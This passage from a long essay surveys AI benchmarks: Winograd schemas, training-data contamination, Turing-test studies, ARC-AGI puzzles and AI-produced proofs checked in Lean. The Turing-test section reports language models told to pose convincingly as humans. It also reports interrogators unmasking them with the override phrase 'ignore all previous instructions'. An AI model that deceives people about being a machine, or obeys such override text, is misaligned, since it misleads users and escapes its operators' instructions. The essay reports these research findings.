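To reach 90%, a model would also need to answer nearly 89% of the remaining 236 questions correctly. A model that did so must have learned either a good deal about how the world works or a very large number of subtler patterns in how people write. We can't tell which from the score alone. Kocijan and colleagues cite experiments by Yanai Elazar and others in which existing models scored considerably lower under stricter grading and different training.

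Several people had expected this outcome. In a February 2011 email, Douglas Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis, who was writing most of the schemas, that the challenge would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that did not address the problem of understanding. Two months later Ed Hovy, another researcher, told one of the organizers that a smart graduate student could probably solve it. Vid Kocijan, later the first author of the review, was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%.

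The review is unusually frank about a challenge that two of its authors, Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped create. They conclude that the test was natural for people and easy to grade but did not measure common sense. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to resolve a pronoun because people use it, which is the same hidden premise as in the chess argument. They also admit that the schemas covered few subjects. Only one involved reasoning about what somebody believes about another person's beliefs, and hardly any touched on crafts or farming. Some colleagues had urged them to make systems explain their answers, but they refused because nobody knew how to grade an explanation. They later found that models with the right answer often could not pick the right reason for it.

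These criticisms make a high score weaker evidence of common sense, but they don't show that the models had none. The review says only that there was "little evidence" that the models could reason with common sense consistently.

### Contamination

A model can also do well on a test because its training data contained the test. The Winograd schemas were prone to this contamination because they were published on the web. Kocijan and colleagues also found that a popular set of practice questions overlapped heavily with the 273 standard sentences, so testing a system on the standard sentences after training it on those questions partly tested its memory.

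Researchers have several ways to look for contamination:

- **Search the training text.** A long run of words that also appears in a test question is a warning sign. This misses translations and paraphrases, and outsiders can't do it when a company keeps its training data secret.
- **Ask for the rest of the question.** A model that completes an unusual test question word for word has probably seen it.
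- **Write new questions.** If a model does much better on published questions than on equally hard ones written after its training, memory is the likely reason.
- **Change details that shouldn't matter.** New names, numbers or answer orders can trip up a model that remembers the original.

OpenAI used the first method on GPT-3 in 2020 and found 132 Winograd schemas in its training text. GPT-3's score was only about 2.6% lower on the schemas without such an overlap, so the leak accounted for little of the result. Another version of the challenge drew its final questions from an unpublished collection, and in June 2019 a system still got 89% of them right. Memorized answers therefore can't be the main reason that systems passed the Winograd challenge.

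### Conversation: Turing's game before 2025

In the game Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to decide which is the person. Nobody can leak the questions because the interrogator makes them up, and the interrogator can also follow up on a suspicious answer. Turing predicted that by about the year 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

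ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, impressed people even though it had no model of the world. In its best-known form it imitated a psychotherapist, picking a keyword from the user's sentence and replying with a stock phrase or turning the sentence into a question. If a user mentioned their mother, it might reply, "Tell me more about your family". A therapist can say this without knowing anything about the family, so the role hid the program's lack of knowledge. People's tendency to attribute human qualities to such programs became known as the ELIZA effect.

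The chatbot Eugene Goostman used a similar disguise in 2014. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and the gaps in its knowledge. At an event in London, 10 of 30 judges took it for a human, and the organizers announced that a machine had passed the Turing test. Turing had forecast that interrogators would identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time, and the organizers treated this as a pass mark. Kocijan and colleagues call the program "clearly non-intelligent".

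### The three-party test of 2025

Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the game with a stricter standard in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, whose results first appeared in 2025. Each interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and an AI system for up to five minutes, then had to choose the human. If the two were indistinguishable, the AI would be chosen half the time. The participants, 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from a paid online panel, played 1,023 games with a median of eight messages per game.

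Some models received only background such as recent news and a short instruction saying that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator they were human. Others were also told to adopt the persona of a young, rather introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. ELIZA was included to check that the interrogators were paying attention.

| AI system | Win rate, students | Win rate, online workers | Overall |
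|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama met the standard. Five minutes might have been too short, so Jones and Bergen later ran 396 games of 15 minutes with other online workers. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%.

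Instructions to adopt a persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without adding to its knowledge or reasoning ability. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the models could appear humanlike but were perhaps less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". He and Jones do not think the instructions invalidate the result, since every program needs some. They also argue that superficial tricks could not be enough, because the machine had to seem more human than the real person it was competing with.

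That argument would be stronger if the people had received the same help. Nobody had told them to play a character, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that the people might have matched the model if they had also been instructed to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% also means that it fitted the interrogators' idea of a person better than most people did. It was not strictly indistinguishable from a person, because an interrogator who reversed every verdict would have spotted it nearly three times in four.

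The transcripts support this reading. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave for their verdicts were most often about style, such as a typo. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it was sarcastic or, as one put it, "I don't think AI would be so rude". That helps explain how a program from the 1960s could do as well as GPT-4o, which was otherwise far more capable. Verdicts that judged a witness human for *not* knowing something an AI would know were among the most accurate. Turing had foreseen that a machine would have to hide its strengths. In his sample dialogue, the witness takes half a minute to add two numbers and gets the answer wrong.

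Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or wrote things like "ignore all previous instructions". Few tried this, and those who did may have been more skillful. Still, the result suggests that passing the test depended partly on who asked the questions. People who knew a lot about language models were no better at the game than anyone else. The study did not recruit specialists or pay people for correct answers.

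### Replications in 2026

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, repeated the test in Finnish, where they expected the model to fail. Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from, and its everyday spoken form differs considerably from the written language. They also removed one objection to the earlier study by asking a model to write its own persona. The persona was a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, makes small mistakes and avoids sounding too balanced. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer.

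ChatGPT 5.2 passed, as only 17 of the judges' 36 final verdicts were right, while 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The judges were misled by their favorite clue, colloquial Finnish, which they cited as a sign of a human author in 23 exchanges and were right in only 2. In earlier experiments, language had been the most reliable way to catch people pretending to belong to a group. It failed here because the judges did not know how well a model could write casual Finnish.

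The test had only 36 judges, so it could easily have missed a moderate ability to spot the machine. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with judges being right about twice as often as wrong. The problem is more severe in *Who are you?* (2026), where an AI imitated one particular person. In one round, the AI won seven of ten games against a human impersonator, a result not statistically distinguishable from chance. If "no significant difference" counts as a pass, running fewer games makes the test easier to pass.

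A system that passes in one setting may also fail in another. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model used the slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. They conclude that the game measures whether a system can pass as a member of a particular group in front of particular judges. That ability is real, and worrying if someone uses it for fraud, but it doesn't show that the system can think in general, which is the question Turing hoped to replace with a practical one.

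### Failures that later models outgrew

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) urged caution about histories like this one, which can make language models look like a series of tricks, each exposed in turn. People often cite an experiment on one system as if it showed a limit of the whole approach, and keep citing it after better systems have arrived.

Several of the failures above clearly came from the training data rather than the approach. BERT could learn the difference between paying and being paid, since a different training set nearly eliminated the error. The benefit even extended somewhat beyond HANS. On a separate test about comparisons, in which one animal was or was not nastier than another, the retrained BERT improved from 28% to 73% on short sentences where its old rule failed, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. CLIP, likewise, lost much less accuracy on unusual photographs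 because it had learned from more varied pictures.

The Winograd review offers a better check because its authors named harder tasks in advance. In 2022 they suggested that a proper test of common sense might require a system to read a long document and answer open questions about it in its own words, or to carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Current language models routinely do both. In the Finnish experiment, a model inferred from a short description of the study how an impostor should behave, then played the part through conversations lasting 30 to 100 minutes. It is hard to see how a shortcut like the one BERT learned could produce that, because there was no answer key to exploit.

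This progress is evidence against concluding from HANS or SQuAD that learning from text could never produce a capable reader. The tests were still flawed, because systems that a single irrelevant sentence could confuse scored 75 points on SQuAD, and a 2019 model could get 90% on the Winograd schemas although it could do little else that a current model can.

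## Puzzles designed to measure learning instead of skill

BERT failed half of the HANS test, but it scored almost 100% after researchers added similar sentences to its training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that every test of a known task has this weakness. Developers can improve a system's skill at the task by building in knowledge or adding training data, so its score is weak evidence of how it would cope with anything new. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns.

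He took Deep Blue as the extreme case of built-in knowledge. At the other extreme, he imagined a program that stores situations, each with the right response, and looks up the nearest match. With unlimited data it could master any video game and still be useless at everything else. OpenAI's program for playing the video game Dota 2 had some of the same weakness. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

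### No way back from chess

In 1973 Allen Newell listed the abilities that chess involves, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Chollet agrees that people use all of them. People can apply these general abilities to chess, but Chollet sees "no clear path from the specific to the general", because a machine can play well without any of them. He thinks Deep Blue's designers learned how to build a chess machine and little, if anything, about human thought.

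Chollet also answered people who complain of the AI effect. He argued that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have an ability to learn that would serve for many other skills, whereas a machine can play well without one. In his view, the intelligence behind Deep Blue was its designers', and a program that records their solution is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. Like the comparison with a phonograph record, this goes too far, because the designers did not choose most of Deep Blue's moves.

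### A formula for learning efficiency

Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

(skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) / (prior knowledge + experience),

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks, with more weight on the ones people value more. He measures the last three quantities by the length of programs, as Legg and Hutter did for their environments.

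Suppose the shortest program that plays a new game well is 1,000 bits long. If the learner's initial state supplies 200 of those bits, its prior knowledge is 0.2. If practice supplies 400 more, its experience is 0.4. The difficulty of generalizing is the fraction of the program that is still missing given the learner's initial state and the simplest program that handles every practice situation. If 400 bits are missing, the difficulty is 0.4. If the learner reaches full skill, counted as 1, it scores 0.4/(0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.67. Another learner that needs twice as much experience to reach full skill scores 0.4/(0.2 + 0.8), or 0.4.

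Deep Blue would score close to zero at chess by this formula, however well it played. Its designers had put the solution into the machine before it played a game, so playing well required almost no generalization.

As with Legg and Hutter's measure, nobody can compute these quantities exactly. Someone also has to choose the tasks and their weights, and Chollet did not present his definition as the only valid one. He advised comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. To compare systems with people, he wanted tasks that assume only what psychologists believe children know very early: that objects persist and move as wholes, that some things pursue goals, and the basics of small numbers and geometry.

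### How an ARC puzzle works

Chollet's own test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of 1,000 puzzles on colored grids. Each puzzle gives about three examples of an input grid and the matching output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new input. Here is a simplified version of one of his puzzles, with 0 for an empty cell, 1 for blue and 2 for red:

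| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 2 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 2 1 |
| Second example | 1 0 0 0 0 2 | 1 2 0 0 0 0 |

After the first example, the rule could be "move red three cells to the right". The second example rules this out, because red moves four cells to the left. In both, red moves toward blue until they touch. If the test grid is a single column with red at the top and blue at the bottom, red should move down to the cell just above blue, although neither example contains vertical movement.

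The design blocks several shortcuts that had worked on earlier tests:

- **Memorizing answers.** The official test puzzles are secret, and each has its own rule.
- **Learning a rule from thousands of cases.** The solver gets only a few examples.
- **Using facts or patterns in language.** The puzzles contain neither.
- **Reverse-engineering a generator.** People made the puzzles by hand.
- **Guessing.** The solver has to draw the whole grid and choose its size.

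The design of the ARC puzzles does not prevent developers from solving them by search. A developer can write a library of grid operations and have a computer try combinations until one fits the examples. The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the secret puzzles this way. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on a later contest, this kind of basic search could have reached 49% in 2020. The design also does not stop a developer from training on homemade puzzles of the same type or spending any amount on computation.

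Chollet had warned that the puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts, and that nobody had shown what else a high score would predict. He wrote that his hopes for ARC "may well prove fully incorrect", as Newell's hopes for chess had.

### OpenAI's o3 and the price of a puzzle

For five years, language models did very badly on these puzzles. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, though far more capable in other ways, scored 5% in 2024. Specialized contest entries reached 55.5% by the end of 2024. The best of them used test-time training, which adjusts a network on the examples in each puzzle before it answers.

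In December 2024, OpenAI had an early version of its o3 model tested by ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet had started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop. The model wrote out long chains of reasoning before it answered. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results for 100 unpublished puzzles:

| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Estimated cost per puzzle |
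|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| High compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve a puzzle. The costs for o3 are rough because OpenAI had not yet set a price. ARC Prize has since recalculated them using the prices of other OpenAI models, and now assumes $80 per million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). In the high setting, o3 used 57 million tokens per puzzle.

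Using 172 times as much computation raised o3's score by less than 12 percentage points. Chollet argued that computation alone could not explain the result, since no amount of it would have brought GPT-4 to this level. He guessed that o3 used a neural network to guide a search through possible chains of reasoning, somewhat as AlphaZero searches through moves. He called the result a genuine breakthrough but did not think o3 was generally intelligent, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

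OpenAI had also trained this version on 75% of the public practice puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the o3 released in April 2025 scored 41% or 53%, depending on the setting. OpenAI said that the released model had no direct training on ARC. These scores do not show how much the practice had helped, because the released model also differed in other ways and had less computation available.

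### Harder puzzles, then games without instructions

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) in March 2025 and began calling the original test ARC-AGI-1. The new puzzles had the same format but combined several rules or applied them in sequence. People needed about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds on the original test. Language models without extended reasoning scored 0% at launch, according to ARC Prize (2025), and reasoning models scored in the single digits. The released version of o3 scored below 3%.

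ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has a few keys or a pointer, but nobody explains the controls or the goal. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how it scores each completed level:

(human baseline actions / player's actions)²

A player who needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level, and later levels count for more. This scoring penalizes blind trial and error, and comes closer than the earlier versions to measuring the efficiency in Chollet's definition. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

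The record rose to 7.8% in early July and 30.2% later that month. At the beginning of September, just over five months after the launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%. These are the best scores for all three versions in ARC Prize's *Results*, as of late November 2026:

| Version | Evidence that people can do it | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the secret puzzles | 98.5%, several models |
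| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two testers solved each puzzle | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | At least two of ten testers finished each game | 100%, GPT-6.2 |

ARC Prize often says that humans score 100% on the two newer tests. This means that some people solved each item, not that anyone solved them all. In ARC-AGI-3, the baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. About half of those people needed more actions, and others never finished, so a typical person would score below 100%, probably well below. The launch comparison exaggerated the gap between people and machines, though a score of 0.5% was still very poor.

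### Practice, computation or general ability?

There is good evidence that models had seen ARC puzzles in training. Models receive the grids as numbers, but while solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred in its reasoning to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the standard ARC colors. Its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colors. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) conclude that the training data contained plenty of ARC material. They can't tell whether Google included it deliberately or how much it raised the score. Knowing the color code does not solve a puzzle, but practicing on similar puzzles can help much more. A model can invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, until few secret puzzles are very different from ones it has practiced.

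Some very narrow systems also did surprisingly well. One prize-winning network, with only 76,000 adjustable numbers, solved 20% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It started each puzzle untrained, then trained for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone. Another network, with 7 million adjustable numbers, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, reports that a program with no neural network solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. So a low or middling score is weak evidence of general intelligence.

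For a while, heavy computation was important for high scores. In late 2025, the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% by having it repeatedly check and revise its answers, but the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the following year with 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%. All of these programs can run offline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* puts the contest's computing budget at $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. If that limit applied to Chen's entry, o3 had cost more than 10,000 times as much per puzzle and scored lower on an easier test. High scores no longer require enormous computation, but a contest entry built for these puzzles may owe its skill to practice instead.

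ARC-AGI-3 provides the best case for general ability, because its designers deliberately made the secret games unlike the 25 public ones. Earlier help from programmers had been unreliable. A harness, software that manages what a model sees and remembers, raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Astra did not need software written for these games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans as it played. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded.

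Astra's score depended heavily on memory. It scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% in OpenAI's own system, which preserved its hidden reasoning between turns. People don't lose their train of thought after every move, so the higher score seems fairer to compare with theirs. That run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or $340 each. Human testers received roughly $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they finished it.

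ARC Prize analyzed how Astra played but not what OpenAI had trained it on, so practice on invented games may have helped. Even if it did, Astra would have learned enough to win unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need. That ability is much broader than Deep Blue's, and Astra can also converse and write programs. The small networks, and perhaps some of the contest entries, repeated the chess pattern of winning at a task without solving intelligence, but Astra does not fit that pattern well.

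Astra's success still doesn't measure intelligence as Chollet defined it. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a player takes in a new game but doesn't account for what the player learned beforehand. Chollet wrote in 2019 that systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes "should not be benchmarked using such a test". A language model is trained on far more text than any person could read, so Astra may adapt quickly because of what it learned in training. Nobody measured the human testers' decades of prior experience either, which in many cases included video games.

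### Did the organizers move the goalposts?

The suspicion is easy to understand, because each time machines did well, the organizers said that this was not general intelligence and had a harder test ready or in preparation. In their report on ARC-AGI-3, they call the gap they want to measure "definitionally a moving target". When they launched that test, Semafor repeated their promise in the headline *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Astra solved the test that September, but ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

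The organizers reply that they published each version with a reason and a baseline from people who took the same test, and that they said from the start that solving ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. The dates support them, and their reasons for making new versions did not depend on a machine's success. They had been working on ARC-AGI-2 since 2022, when language models still scored near zero on the first version, and they had begun ARC-AGI-3 by December 2024, before ARC-AGI-2 was out. In 2019, Chollet had already listed the fixed format as a weakness and suggested an interactive test scored by how much feedback the solver needs.

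After Astra's release, however, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. Their claims are therefore harder to check than the foundation's denial.

Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This standard stays the same from one version of the puzzles to the next, but it is hard to confirm that a machine has met it. One such task is enough to deny that a machine is generally intelligent, while a failure to find one may only mean that the designers have run out of ideas.

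The standard for "easy" has also loosened. The first puzzles took people half a minute, but a game could qualify for ARC-AGI-3 if only two of its ten testers finished it. For its next test, ARC Prize is considering open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. Few people could invent something important or improve an AI system on request. If the foundation denies that a machine is generally intelligent because it can't do these things, the complaint about moving goalposts will be much stronger than it was for the first three versions.

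## Theorems proved by AI and the question of mathematical understanding

On 7 September 2026, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster declared a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" in his field, as Howlett reported in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. He was reacting to an AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI announced the proof the next day.

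The comparison with Deep Blue partly fits, because a machine had again done something people can do only by thinking hard. But early AI researchers valued chess mainly as a test of intelligence, while mathematicians wanted the answer about fluids for its own sake. Some mathematicians and philosophers reply that theorems were a proxy too, because the real aim of mathematics is understanding.

### Four results from 2026

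In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) found no "world-beating breakthrough" among AI's results. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had proposed in 1946. The conjecture concerns the maximum number of pairs among n points on a plane that can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected this maximum to grow barely faster than n, staying below n^1.01, or n raised to any other fixed power above 1, once n is large enough. The model proved that this bound fails for some fixed power above 1. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder. Physics World quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar as saying that it showed AI models could have "original ingenious ideas".

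The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the equations give the fluid an infinite speed somewhere after a finite time. No real fluid can do this. OpenAI proved that the equations allow it if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to Live Science. That is about a century of work for one agent running nonstop. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the approach after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies this.

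The September result relied on an outside force, which most experts leave out of the problem. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved, with heavy use of AI, that blowup can happen without one. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao explains that they followed one of the expected routes. They computed an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

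Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The hypothesis implies that the best standard estimate of the number of primes below x is never off by much more than √x.

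Anthropic's model Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis in August, though Anthropic reported that Claude improved a related result in the attempt. Alpöge then guided Claude through months of repeated attempts that led to the November proof. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of computer code, and there is no paper. Alpöge estimates that a readable version would be more than 250,000 pages long, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day.

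In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count the famous ones solved each year. From 2015 to 2025, about three were solved per year, none with AI. In 2026, 13 were solved, all with AI, although one of these is a candidate theory of physics, not a theorem.

### How a proof checker works

The code for the Riemann hypothesis is in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone first defines a number as even if it equals 2k for some whole number k. They then write the two numbers as 2m and 2n, give m + n as the k for the sum, and cite a rule that makes 2m + 2n equal to 2(m + n). A small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic and the theorems it has already accepted. If any step fails, Lean rejects the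 proof, whoever wrote it.

A proof that passes can still disappoint in a few ways. Eight days before the Riemann release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four questions to ask about any AI proof in Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes the checks that answered them in this case:

1. Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean? Lean's main library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. It was there before the proof existed, so nobody could have tailored it to fit.
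2. Does the code compile? Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled it independently, and others repeated this.
3. Does it prove that exact statement? Two separate comparison tools confirmed that it does.
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result on 21 November. The Riemann hypothesis is therefore true, although nobody has read the whole proof.

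When a proof exists both in Lean and in ordinary language, Lean checks only the Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example. A user gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this version, but the user's original proof was still wrong.

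Bastounis and his co-authors found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof. In one place, the paper controls a function by using four more of its derivatives than the result involves, while the matching step in Lean needs five. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that Lean has established the theorem, but they argue that people still have to referee the paper.

### Why exact checking suits machines

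A system with an exact checker can be useful even if it is wrong most of the time. Suppose only one in 1,000 of a model's attempted proofs is correct. In 10,000 attempts, it will produce about 10 correct proofs and 9,990 faulty ones, and Lean will accept only the correct ones. A human referee who wrongly passed 1% of the faulty proofs would let through about 100 of them, so most of the accepted proofs would be wrong. Lean is also useful in training, because a program can reward a model for every proof that Lean accepts, without anyone having to grade the work.

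AlphaTensor's designers had to turn matrix multiplication into a game before a machine could search for better methods. The proof checker Lean turns much of mathematics into a similar game, in which each proof step is like a move and an accepted proof is a win. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes steps and Lean checks them. The system solved nine open problems that Erdős had posed.

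In his slides for the talk *Math 2.0* (2026), Tao gives two more reasons that AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics. A proof requires no equipment or experiments, and an enormous amount of mathematical writing is available for training. He thinks that, for these reasons, AI companies prioritized mathematics over work that nobody can check exactly.

The longest proofs used to be too laborious to check by computer. Claude has since produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. According to Anthropic, this took 11 days, and the proof contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

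### The case that theorems were a proxy

David Bessis, a former research mathematician, made this case in April, before any of the four results. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), he argues that mathematicians award credit for hard proofs, although much of the real work lies in finding the right concepts. His main evidence is his own career. He became known for settling a classical problem, but the solution depended on a definition from an earlier paper that he never submitted to a journal. That paper also contained the theorem he ranks as the second-best of his life. The theorem was easy to state and prove once he had the definitions, and the hard part was sensing that such a theorem ought to exist.

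One career is limited evidence, and Bessis himself says that research doesn't always go this way. The work on Navier–Stokes without a force seems to have gone differently, since experts already had a route in mind and the hard part was completing it.

Tao makes a broader version of the argument in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). In the past, solving a hard problem usually brought other benefits, such as new techniques, students trained in them and eventually textbooks. Mathematicians could therefore use solved problems as a measure of those benefits. Tao warns that the measure will fail once people pursue it for its own sake, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

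The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede explain in *After Math* (2026) why proof and understanding used to go together. No person could produce an enormously complicated proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true, so a correct proof was good evidence that somebody understood it. Like the hidden premise about chess, this holds for people but may fail for a machine. With AI and Lean, mathematicians can now have a correct proof that no person understands. De Toffoli and Duede call such a proof an answer rather than a solution, because it doesn't supply ideas that mathematicians can share and use elsewhere.

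Although De Toffoli and Duede accept that Lean makes the theorems certain, they dispute how much such proofs are worth to people. Their later article on the Riemann hypothesis was headlined *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, but the quotation marks around "proof" reflect the same complaint about intelligibility. Similarly, Tao would treat a verified proof as "incomplete", though not necessarily wrong, if no person could properly explain it.

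Mathematicians who judge AI proofs by whether they improve human understanding are applying a standard older than the machines. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics. Thurston's own work also shows why complete proofs matter. De Toffoli and Duede recall that two critics used one of his major theorems as an example of a great insight that could become a "roadblock" for others because its proofs had gaps.

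Readable proofs can also be wrong. On the day Alpöge released his code, a Stanford mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

### The case that the answers mattered

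Najib Idrissi, a mathematician in Paris, mostly agrees with Bessis and Tao. But in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), he objects that knowing whether a statement is true has value of its own, "sometimes enormous". For example, mathematicians have been proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" for a century, and they can now drop the "if", even though they can't yet follow the proof.

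An answer can also take results away. The exponential time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. It says that every method needs time of at least 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. In late October, OpenAI's AI refuted it with a method whose running time, described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is roughly 2 to the power

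n × (log log n)/√(log n).

The fraction that multiplies n eventually falls below any fixed c, so the hypothesis is false. Researchers had used it to argue that many other problems are hard, such as finding the largest group of people who all know one another. Those arguments lost their support whether or not anyone learned anything from the proof.

The value of an answer alone varies from problem to problem. Mathematicians had expected the unit distance conjecture to be true, so its disproof changed their minds. Hardly anyone doubted the Riemann hypothesis, which computers had confirmed for the first 12 trillion zeros. Five days before the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that a solution would not radically change how people model the weather, and he worried that an AI solution might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. The critics' argument is strongest for problems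 like the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes, where people hoped to gain more from the method than from the answer.

Even so, mathematicians had chosen these problems themselves, whereas Deep Blue won at chess, a stand-in for general intelligence, and left the problem of building general intelligence as open as before. People had also named the Riemann hypothesis as a test in advance. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that for three decades it had been the obvious mathematical warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He added that, with earlier results, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

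### From a correct proof to an understood one

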